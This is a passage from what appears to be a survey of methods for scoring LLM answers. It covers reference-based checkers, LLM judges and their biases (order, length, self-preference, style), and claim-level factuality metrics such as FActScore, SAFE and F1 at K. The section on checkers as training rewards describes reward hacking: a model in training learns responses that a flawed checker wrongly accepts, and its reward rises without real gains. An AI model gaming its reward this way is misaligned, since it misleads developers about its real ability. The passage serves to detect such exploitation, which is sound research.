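A false statement about the specific thing the question asks for reduces the result to a quarter of its value. The model's overall estimate that the response is correct also counts toward the final score, with a weight of 10%.

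FactForm could settle how to score response D. If the note lists both of Jordan's comebacks, in 1995 and 2001, it supports the answer "2001", and D gets nearly full marks even though it doesn't match the reference. D still fails if the search finds only the first comeback.

FactForm has no "cannot judge" option. In the development data, 79% to 89% of the answers that earlier scorers had left unjudged were correct, so excluding them would have biased the results.

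On the new answers, FactForm averaged 0.077 across the two error columns, compared with 0.112 for the best existing scorer. FactForm did better because it rejected fewer correct answers, but it accepted wrong ones more often than the yes-or-no judge did. The note also lowered ordinary judges' average error by just under 0.02.

Retrieval can also introduce mistakes. For a question about which number on the Beaufort wind scale corresponds to a gale, FactForm accepted "9" instead of 8 because a loosely worded note described gales as spanning forces 8 and 9. The yes-or-no judge was more accurate than FactForm on answers marked correct in EVOUNA. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer, and its advantage in average error disappeared when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek and the comparison covered only answers that every scorer had judged. Retrieval therefore seems most useful for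 old or incomplete reference lists and may add little for a newly checked benchmark.

### String check first, model second

For mathematics, Huang and colleagues used a cascade, in which a language model checks only the answers that a rule-based check rejects. For short factual answers, the first step can be exact match. If 60 of 100 responses match exactly, the model has to check only the other 40.

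A response passes this cascade if either scorer accepts it. The model checks only the responses that the string check rejects, so it cannot catch a wrong answer that the string check accepts. The string check should therefore be strict. In the pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. Containment reduced rejected correct answers from 48 to 19, but it accepted two of the wrong ones.

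A response can match the reference exactly and still be wrong if the reference is wrong. In the Ohio question, "Cleveland" passes the first check although it is no longer correct. Recording which step accepted each response makes such errors easier to find, because a reviewer can sample string matches and model verdicts separately. If the matcher's error rate has been measured against human labels, evaluators can use it to correct the total.

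### Checkers as training rewards

Developers also use these scorers to train models. The model attempts a problem many times, the scorer compares each final answer with the reference, and training makes accepted responses more likely. The scorer's mistakes therefore affect both the model's score and what it learns.

When a rule-based checker makes an error, it usually rejects a correct answer. A correct solution gets no reward if its answer is in a form the rules don't cover, so the model being trained may learn the expected format before it learns much mathematics. If the checker rejects every correct answer to a problem, the model can learn nothing useful from that problem.

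A model-based checker recognises more of these answers, but it can also accept wrong responses that look right. This may be rare in an ordinary test, but training reinforces whatever is rewarded. If the model being trained happens to produce a kind of response that the checker wrongly accepts, that kind of response becomes more common. An error rate measured on ordinary answers can therefore badly underestimate the error rate during training.

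Huang and colleagues found this trade-off when they used checkers as rewards. Model-based checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training, particularly after being fine-tuned to check answers. The reward could keep rising without a matching improvement in real accuracy.

A cascade doesn't remove this weakness, since the model still checks any response that the rules reject. Developers can detect exploitation by regularly scoring a sample of responses with a different checker and having people read some of the rewarded responses. If the training reward rises while the other checker's score stays flat, the model being trained is probably exploiting the original checker.

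## Letting a language model judge without a reference answer

When someone asks for advice on leaving a job, a travel article or a reply to a friend's message, two very different responses can be equally good, so a benchmark has no single correct answer to store. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what information judges need, concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many acceptable outputs. In the study, a judge given a reference summary flagged more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

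Such tasks require either human raters or a *reference-free judge*, a language model that is given only the request and the response. Researchers also use these judges on factual questions that have no written references, which is much riskier.

### Scores and choices

A judge can score one response at a time. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, a comparison of judges, asked for the score in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good", and as a yes-or-no answer to whether the response is good. For the yes-or-no version, they used the probabilities that the judge gave to the two words:

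$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}.$$

Scoring takes only one call per response, but the scores tend to bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that scores varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look good in isolation.

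In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. This makes small differences easier to see, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems (63 systems form 1,953 pairs), so researchers often compare every system with one fixed opponent instead.

The verdicts are combined into a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a system wins. Suppose a system wins 50 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 30. Han and Kim count a tie as half a win, which gives 60%. Gera and colleagues leave ties out, which gives 62.5%.

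A win rate also depends on the opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, allows for this by giving each system $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assuming that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. If X beats Y in 75% of comparisons, X is three times as strong as Y. If Y beats Z in two-thirds of them, Y is twice as strong as Z. The model then predicts that X would beat Z in 6/7 of comparisons (86%), even if the two were never compared. This prediction can be wrong if Z is good at the tasks on which X is weak, because a single strength per system doesn't account for differences between tasks.

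### MT-Bench and the 85% figure

The standard reference for this method is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the responses. GPT-4 also compared them, in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The table shows how often two raters agreed on responses to the initial questions, not the follow-ups.

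| Raters | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random raters | 50% | 33% |

The 85% figure that people usually quote covers only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. In the other 484 (36%), at least one of the two gave no clear winner.

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, but that doesn't mean it is a better judge than a person. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response in every pair. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 80% of the time, while two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

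Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two systems, from 70% for similar systems to nearly 100% for those far apart, excluding ties. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. A judge's agreement rate on MT-Bench is therefore a poor guide to how well it can tell two good modern systems apart.

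### Twenty-one judges on the same tests

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger comparison. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges made by nine providers. They used three sets of pairs:

- 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, labelled with people's preferences.
- 350 pairs from *JudgeBench* (2024), labelled for objective correctness.
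- 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a chosen and a rejected response.

They measured agreement with the labels, consistency across repeated runs of the same judge, and bias. The table shows some of their results. *Repeatability* is Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle more than two runs. *Position bias* is how far the first response's share of wins is from one half, and the *flip rate* is how often the verdict changes when the responses swap places. The last three columns are for MT-Bench.

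| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability | Position bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.057 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.083 | 11.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.192 | 18.9% |

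On MT-Bench, raw agreement was between 79% and 85% for all 21 judges, while kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues explain the gap by chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. But the arithmetic doesn't work. An agreement of 0.85 with a chance level of one third gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78,$$

and even with a chance level of one half, kappa would be 0.70.

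Ties probably account for the rest of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted. So the two figures can describe the same judge on different sets of comparisons. By the same calculation, the 63% agreement between two people gives a kappa of about 0.45. The judges' low kappas on MT-Bench therefore seem to reflect how often people disagree about close pairs more than any special weakness in the judges.

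Kappa can also mislead because of how a benchmark presents its pairs. RewardBench's usual loading program for prompted judges puts the chosen response first in every pair. The correct label is always "first", so chance agreement equals observed agreement, which makes every judge's kappa exactly 0. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappas rose to between 0.62 and 0.90.

The judges' ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th and fifth. Matching people's taste is a different skill from recognising a correct answer, and MT-Bench hardly separates the judges on matching taste. All 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie within 0.14 of each other, compared with a range of 0.60 on JudgeBench.

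Repeatability is weak evidence of either skill, since a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable but useless. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and also had the strongest position bias.

### Order

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of two responses affects a model's verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of very similar responses, and each judge compared the pairs in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. When the order changed a judge's verdict, all three usually favoured the first response. The test was hard, since even a person might not see a difference between some of the responses.

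Current judges do better on ordinary pairs, but the effect remains. In the 2026 comparison, flip rates averaged 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Han and Kim's five judges were consistent on 78.5% to 89.4% of battles between real chatbots.

The flip rate and the position bias need to be read together. MiniMax M2.7 flips nearly as often as Qwen 3 8B, but its position bias is about a tenth as large because its flips go in both directions and mostly cancel out. Such a judge may still rank systems fairly, although many of its individual verdicts are arbitrary.

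The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders, counting a win if the verdicts agree and a tie if they don't. This doubles the number of judgments. Randomizing the order requires no extra judgments and removes the average bias over many comparisons, but individual verdicts remain as unreliable as before. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three sample judgments to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much, and they warn that the samples may introduce new biases.

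### Length

A longer response may contain more useful information, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake. To isolate the bias toward length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 responses that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made them longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.

Norman and colleagues used a broader measure, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias is no longer a leading concern under ordinary pairwise instructions. That seems too confident, because their measure mixes bias with quality, and the two can cancel out if, for example, the longer responses happen to be slightly worse. They also used only one prompt, and they caution against assuming that the result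 holds for others. Repeating the padded-list test on current judges would measure length bias more directly.

*Length-controlled win rates*, which Dubois and colleagues proposed in 2024 for the AlpacaEval benchmark, correct for answer length after the judging. The method fits a model in which the log-odds of winning depend on the two systems and on the difference in length between their answers, then predicts the win rate with that difference set to zero. Suppose a system wins 60% of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and its extra length contributes 0.30 in each of them. Subtracting that contribution leaves 0.11, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

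If a system's responses are longer because they cover more of what the user asked, the correction may remove some of that advantage because the fitted model attributes it to length bias.

### The judge's own model and its relatives

A judge may prefer text that it wrote itself or that a related model wrote. Researchers measure this by comparing the judge with people. If $W_J(a,b)$ is the rate at which system $a$ beats system $b$ according to the judge, and $W_H(a,b)$ is the rate according to people, the judge's bias towards $a$ is the average of

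$$W_J(a,b) - W_H(a,b)$$

over all opponents $b$. Subtracting the human rate matters because a strong model should win often, whoever the judge is.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish a bias. Gera and colleagues found some cases of models favouring their own answers, but no consistent pattern.

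The evidence from 2026 is stronger, though still mixed. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all favoured systems from their own provider, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its own provider's systems lower than people did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the team behind Chatbot Arena, in which most of 12 judges favoured their own responses and those of related models. Familiarity may be the cause. Later work reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) ties the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, as well as to who wrote it, which would explain how a judge can favour another company's models.

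A reference answer, if one exists, seems to help with self-preference too. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no marked self-preference when the judge had a reference answer in its prompt. Without one, the main remedy is to add judges from other model families. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) popularised panels of several smaller models instead of a single large one.

A panel of judges works well only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time when they all make the same ones. Han and Kim tested how independent three inexpensive judges from different providers were. All three disagreed with the human voter on 15.8% of battles, against the 3.5% expected from independent disagreements. Some of these disagreements must come from odd choices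 by voters, so the rate doesn't measure the judges' shared errors exactly. Still, the majority of five judges ranked the systems less accurately than the best single judge, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 against 0.89.

Han and Kim also looked at 23 pairs of systems for which people had a clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified the favourite in 22 pairs, and both got the same one wrong, so checking one against the other caught no errors. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed all but one of Luna's errors, but left only eight of the 23 pairs with a clear conclusion. Someone without human votes couldn't have known which of these situations they were in.

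The problem gets worse if developers use the judge to build the systems it later ranks. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an undated university blog post, uses BM25, a classic keyword search method, as an example. If the relevant documents are defined as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 gets a perfect score. The post argues that combining judges from different model families doesn't remove this circularity.

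### Tone and formatting

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing model judges warns that they can give too much weight to grammar and formatting and reward confident-sounding responses even when they are inaccurate.

One way to measure such effects is to write two versions of the same response, such as one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and bullet points, and have the judge compare them in both orders. If the content is identical, a consistent preference must come from the presentation. The same method works for tone. If 1994 is the wrong year, a correctness judge should reject both "It was 1994" and "I think it was 1994." The audit of 21 judges didn't include a test of this kind, so there are no comparable figures for them.

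MT-Bench results offer indirect evidence that style can strongly affect a model judge's scores. Zheng and colleagues trained two versions of the small model Vicuna-7B, one on about 3,000 selected conversations and the other on a far larger set. GPT-4 gave their answers almost the same average score, 5.95 and 6.00 out of 10, but the two versions scored 37.3% and 47.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A few thousand good examples were enough to teach the model a style that GPT-4 scored about as highly, but not the knowledge that MMLU tests.

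The judge's instructions can strengthen such preferences. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, warns that prompts rewarding clarity, brevity and structure will favour models such as OpenAI's o3. Google recommends using a separate evaluator for each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing is less likely to raise the accuracy score. Lagonsin's account gives no figures for how much this helps.

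### Questions that the judge can't answer

Without a reference answer, a model judging the Jordan question must have its own information about when Jordan came back. If that information includes both comebacks, the model may accept D ("2001"). But if it doesn't reliably include the year, the model has little basis for rejecting C, which gives 1994 in a fluent sentence.

JudgeBench tests judges on pairs like B and C, where one response is right and the other is wrong. In 2024, GPT-4o picked the correct response in only 56.6% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, even though the prompt had it write its own answer first. By spring 2026, Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two tests used different prompts, so the exact gain is uncertain, but it is clearly large. Small or older judges still score lower, with Qwen 3 8B at only 64.5%.

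Other studies have found similar results. In *No Free Labels* (2025), which collected expert labels for 1,200 responses, reference-free judges agreed well with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports a judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on correct responses and its accuracy on wrong ones. The judge scored 0.645 with neither a reference nor background information, 0.852 with background information and 0.919 with a reference.

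Most of the errors are false acceptances, where the judge accepts a wrong answer. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human labels. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, false acceptances made up 60–65% of the three best judges' errors.

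These errors can inflate a score more than the judge's accuracy would suggest. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The judge can't answer 20 of the questions itself and accepts every response to them, but it makes no other mistakes. If the model's wrong answers are spread evenly, eight of them fall on those 20 questions, and the reported accuracy is 68%. But questions that are hard for the judge are usually hard for the model too. If the model gets all 20 wrong, the reported accuracy is 80%.

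A model judge can also accept a wrong answer to a problem it is able to solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 elementary mathematics problems that it could solve, together with wrong solutions from weaker models. It accepted the wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to solve the problem first reduced this to six, but it often copied the mistake from the solutions it was judging. When it solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing those solutions, and then used its own answer as a reference, it failed in three trials.

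False rejections show a similar pattern. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that judges reject correct answers more often on questions they can't answer, yet two-thirds to four-fifths of these rejections are on questions they answer correctly. Quizzing a judge can therefore reveal that it knows too little, but a good score doesn't show that it grades well. For factual questions, writing references is usually better. If you can't write them for the whole benchmark, Kranti and Vajjala advise checking the judge on a sample with references before relying on it for the rest.

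### Ranking whole systems

Gera and colleagues tested how well 48 reference-free judges rank whole systems, using 63 systems that had each answered the same 500 requests. Forty of the judges were ten language models, each prompted in four ways, and the other eight were *reward models*, networks trained to score responses. They compared each judge's ranking with the ranking from human votes in Chatbot Arena.

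The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B using the five labels, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, so it put about one in 12 pairs of systems in the wrong order. A reward model with only eight billion parameters reached 0.82. The type of verdict requested mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Numerical scores and labels generally worked better than comparisons with one fixed system, except with GPT-4o.

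Judges that did well on single responses weren't always the best at ranking systems. Most of the judges overrated a model called Athene-70B, and many placed it first. They also underrated an older version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking and had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges with larger biases of this kind produced worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56).

Many judges also exaggerated the gap between systems. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. This *decisiveness* correlated with better rankings (0.55), since a larger gap is easier to detect in a small sample. Because of the exaggeration, a judge's win rate shouldn't be read as the share of users who would prefer a system.

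Judges that rank systems well in one study may not do so in another. Gera and colleagues compared judges' rankings of 63 systems, some strong and some weak, with human votes on different requests. Han and Kim's judges ranked only nine systems, but on the same battles as the voters, and their taus ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* reports that judges' rank correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often reordered the models. It advises against using these judges to rank models on such work.

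### The case for model judges

Low agreement between model judges and people may partly reflect disagreement among the people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam essay scores of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it never mentioned the decisive section of the law. Three LLM judges, which had a model answer, gave it between 5.5 and 6. This is one striking case, not an average, but the MT-Bench figures show that people often disagree. Even when all 12 judges in the Chatbot Arena team's analysis chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, and judge error probably doesn't explain all of the remaining disagreement.

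Human disagreement explains less of a judge's error when whole systems are compared, because one voter's odd choice matters little among a hundred. A judge's bias doesn't average out. Han and Kim measured how many verdicts it took to identify, in at least 95% of repeated samples, the system that people preferred. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts for 22 of 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more for eight pairs. But Claude Opus 5.5 never reached the 95% rate on eight pairs, and Luna never reached it on 16. A good judge is thus less noisy than individual voters, but collecting more verdicts doesn't correct a biased one.

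Model judges are cheap. Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 per answer for a judge with a reference, and a reference-free prompt should cost about the same, or about $8 for 10,000 verdicts. Most judges are also repeatable. In Han and Kim's study, each judge gave the same final verdict three times in a row on 81% to 100% of battles. But repeatability depends on the temperature setting. Earlier work that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, where a model almost always picks its most likely next word, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

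Newer models are better judges of correctness. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, even with GPT-5.4's reasoning switched off. On MT-Bench, the same three models scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. If people agree with each other at only about 0.45 there, a better judge has little room to score higher. The success of Han and Kim's two cheaper judges also shows that newer or larger models don't always match people's taste more closely.

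### Auditing a judge

According to Lagonsin, Google advises teams to run the judge several times on the same responses and treat large swings in its judgments as a sign that its instructions are ambiguous. Google also advises them to compare the judge's decisions with those of human experts, using a chance-corrected measure, and to use several evaluators, including at least two different models, and watch for disagreement between them.

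The last recommendation, to use consensus between models to spot problems without immediate human review, is the weakest. Disagreement between two models is a useful warning, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because both can make the same error, as Haiku and Flash-Lite did.

Norman and colleagues propose a similar minimum test with more specific thresholds. It requires at least three runs at temperature 0, both response orders, and two benchmarks, one for preference and one for correctness. A judge with repeatability above 0.95 must also have a position bias below 0.10. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash would fail, although they would look like the two best judges by repeatability alone. Teams could reasonably add a padded-list test and a formatting test, since neither needs new human labels.

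None of these checks replaces human labels for the task at hand. Bavaresco (2025) recommends collecting these labels before using a judge for any task. How many labels are needed, and when they justify replacing human raters, are statistical questions. Bavaresco (2025) also found that having judges reason step by step didn't reliably improve their agreement with people.

Published results should include enough detail for others to repeat the judging. Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asks for tests of bias, estimates of how much judges' errors depend on each other, and a record of the procedure. That record should include the exact model version, because providers sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it. If a leaderboard's judge is updated, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable, and the older responses need to be judged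 again.

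## Scoring long answers by claims and rubrics

A biography of Michael Jordan might contain 30 correct statements and five wrong ones. A strict yes-or-no judge would fail it, just as it would fail a biography with 35 errors. Scoring each sentence separately doesn't fully solve this. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

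Researchers break the scoring of long answers into smaller checks in two ways. *Claim checking* splits the response into single statements and looks each one up. In *rubric scoring*, an expert lists what a good answer to the question should and shouldn't contain, and a model checks the response against the list.

### What experts look for

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields to choose between two long answers and explain their choice. The questions came from Reddit, and the answers from its users or GPT-3. Each question took a specialist 15 to 30 minutes.

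Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that non-specialists had written for an earlier study. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the non-specialists 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the specialists' explanations and six of the non-specialists', while non-specialists more often favoured answers for being concise or specific. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow. The two groups judged different questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

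No automatic score predicted the specialists' choices well:

| Method | Agreement with specialists' choices |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 57% |
| ROUGE | 58% |
| BLEURT | 62% |
| Picking the longer answer | 68% |
| GPT-3 trained on human preferences | 69% |
| Another specialist | 80% |

With only 129 pairs, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Picking the longer answer was also unreliable, matching 48% to 61% of overall preferences in four other sets of comparisons.

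One answer may be more complete and another easier to read, and specialists weigh these qualities differently. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. A single overall score can't reproduce different sets of priorities. Scoring a single quality is easier. QAFactEval, which compares an answer with source documents, matched 69% of judgments about factual accuracy in one dataset, but only 50% to 54% of overall preferences. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend scoring qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately. The metrics they tested predate current model judges, but better judges won't remove the disagreement among specialists.

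### FActScore step by step

FActScore measures only accuracy. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies, which consist mostly of specific statements that Wikipedia can confirm. The automatic version works as follows:

1. Ask the model for a biography of a named person, and set aside refusals.
2. Have a language model cut the response into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each.
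3. For each fact, retrieve passages from Wikipedia.
4. Ask a language model whether the fact is true, given those passages.
5. Report the share of facts that Wikipedia supports.

If $A$ is the list of facts in a response and $C$ is the knowledge source, the score of the response is

$$f = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

and a model's FActScore is the average over the responses that aren't refusals. The formula gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong birthplace costs as much as a wrong cause of death. It also assumes that support is never debatable and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

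People first checked the facts by hand, which cost about $4 per biography. Two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which model wrote the biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

Min and colleagues report that the automatic version comes within 2% of the human score. This figure compares total scores, and no single version came that close for all three models. One version, which used a small LLaMA model and a second statistical check, was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Another, which used ChatGPT as the checker, was off by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8. Both ranked the three models correctly. The ChatGPT version was better at judging single facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting false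 facts, which raised the total. The LLaMA version made mistakes in both directions, which partly cancelled out.

### SAFE and the cost of searching

A checker may reject a true statement because it is missing from the page the checker consults. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected the statement because Wikipedia's page on Flaherty doesn't confirm it, although its page on the film does.

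SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, dates from 2024 and uses Google Search instead:

1. A language model cuts the response into single facts.
2. It rewrites each fact to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the title.
3. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It writes a search query and reads the results, five times by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

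Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 facts from biographies, let them use the internet freely, and compared the majority verdicts with the results of three automatic methods. One was their own method, BAFE, which checks a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the fact.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
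|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

The comparison puts FActScore at a disadvantage because it checks whether Wikipedia supports a fact, while the annotators could use any website. Some of the disagreements therefore come from the difference in sources.

Zhao and colleagues also used BAFE to test the effect of length. In GPT-4o's biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were supported, compared with 90.5% at 500 words. The model seemed to run out of facts it could state reliably. Early errors weren't the main cause of the drop, because planting a false date in the first sentence hardly affected the accuracy of the rest. Since precision fell with length, a model that writes short answers has an advantage on precision even if it has no more knowledge than other models.

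### Adding recall with F1 at K

FActScore measures precision, so "Michael Jordan played basketball" would score 100% as a biography. Min and colleagues give a less extreme example, a biography of Mary I of England in which every statement is true. It describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she became queen.

F1 at K, which SAFE's developers introduced, adds a recall term. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, a later claim checker, use the same measure. Suppose a response makes $N$ claims, of which $S$ have support, and a full answer should contain at least $K$ supported claims. Then

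$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K},$$

with a score of 0 if $S$ is 0. Here are the scores of three imaginary biographies for two choices of $K$:

| Biography | Supported claims | Precision | F1 at 40 | F1 at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Long | 90 of 120 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

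The short biography scores highest on precision, the medium one when $K$ is 40, and the long one when $K$ is 90, despite its 30 unsupported claims. Choosing $K$ means deciding how many errors a reader should tolerate in return for more information.

The effect is as large with real models. *HalluLens* (2025) reports results for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1 at $K = 64$ was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Raising $K$ to 178 lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score to 66.4.

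Song and colleagues set $K$ for each type of question to the median number of claims in responses from all the tested models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. With either rule, adding several wordy models to a comparison can raise $K$ and lower the other models' scores, even though their responses haven't changed. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and instead reports the number of supported claims alongside precision.

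The recall term also counts any true claim, whether or not a reader needs it. The biography of Mary I could reach full recall by naming all her stepmothers, without explaining how she came to the throne.

### Claims that mislead and sources that are silent

Suppose a response states that Michael Jordan "retired in October 1993 and returned to the NBA in 2001." A claim checker would split this into two true claims and score the response 100%. But because the response leaves out his 1995 comeback, a reader would conclude that Jordan was away for almost eight years.

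Other statements lose their meaning when split into parts. Song and colleagues cite a sentence arguing that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be for serious misconduct, not political disagreement. The sentence claims a connection between its parts, so checking each part separately misses the claim.

Answers can also be split too finely. SAFE divided one description of Longwood House, a museum about Napoleon, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." A response with one true sentence and one false one has a precision of 50% if each counts as one claim. If the checker splits the true sentence into four claims but not the false one, precision rises to 80%.

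VeriScore uses the neighbouring sentences as context and extracts only verifiable claims, which leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. This method avoids many badly split claims but wouldn't help with the Jordan response, whose two claims are complete and easy to verify.

A checker's accuracy also depends on its source. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore counts both of the last two groups as unsupported, so a low score may mean that a response has many errors or only that its claims are hard to find online. The source can also be wrong. In one Wikipedia article that Min and colleagues checked, the text credited a film with several awards, while a table correctly listed one.

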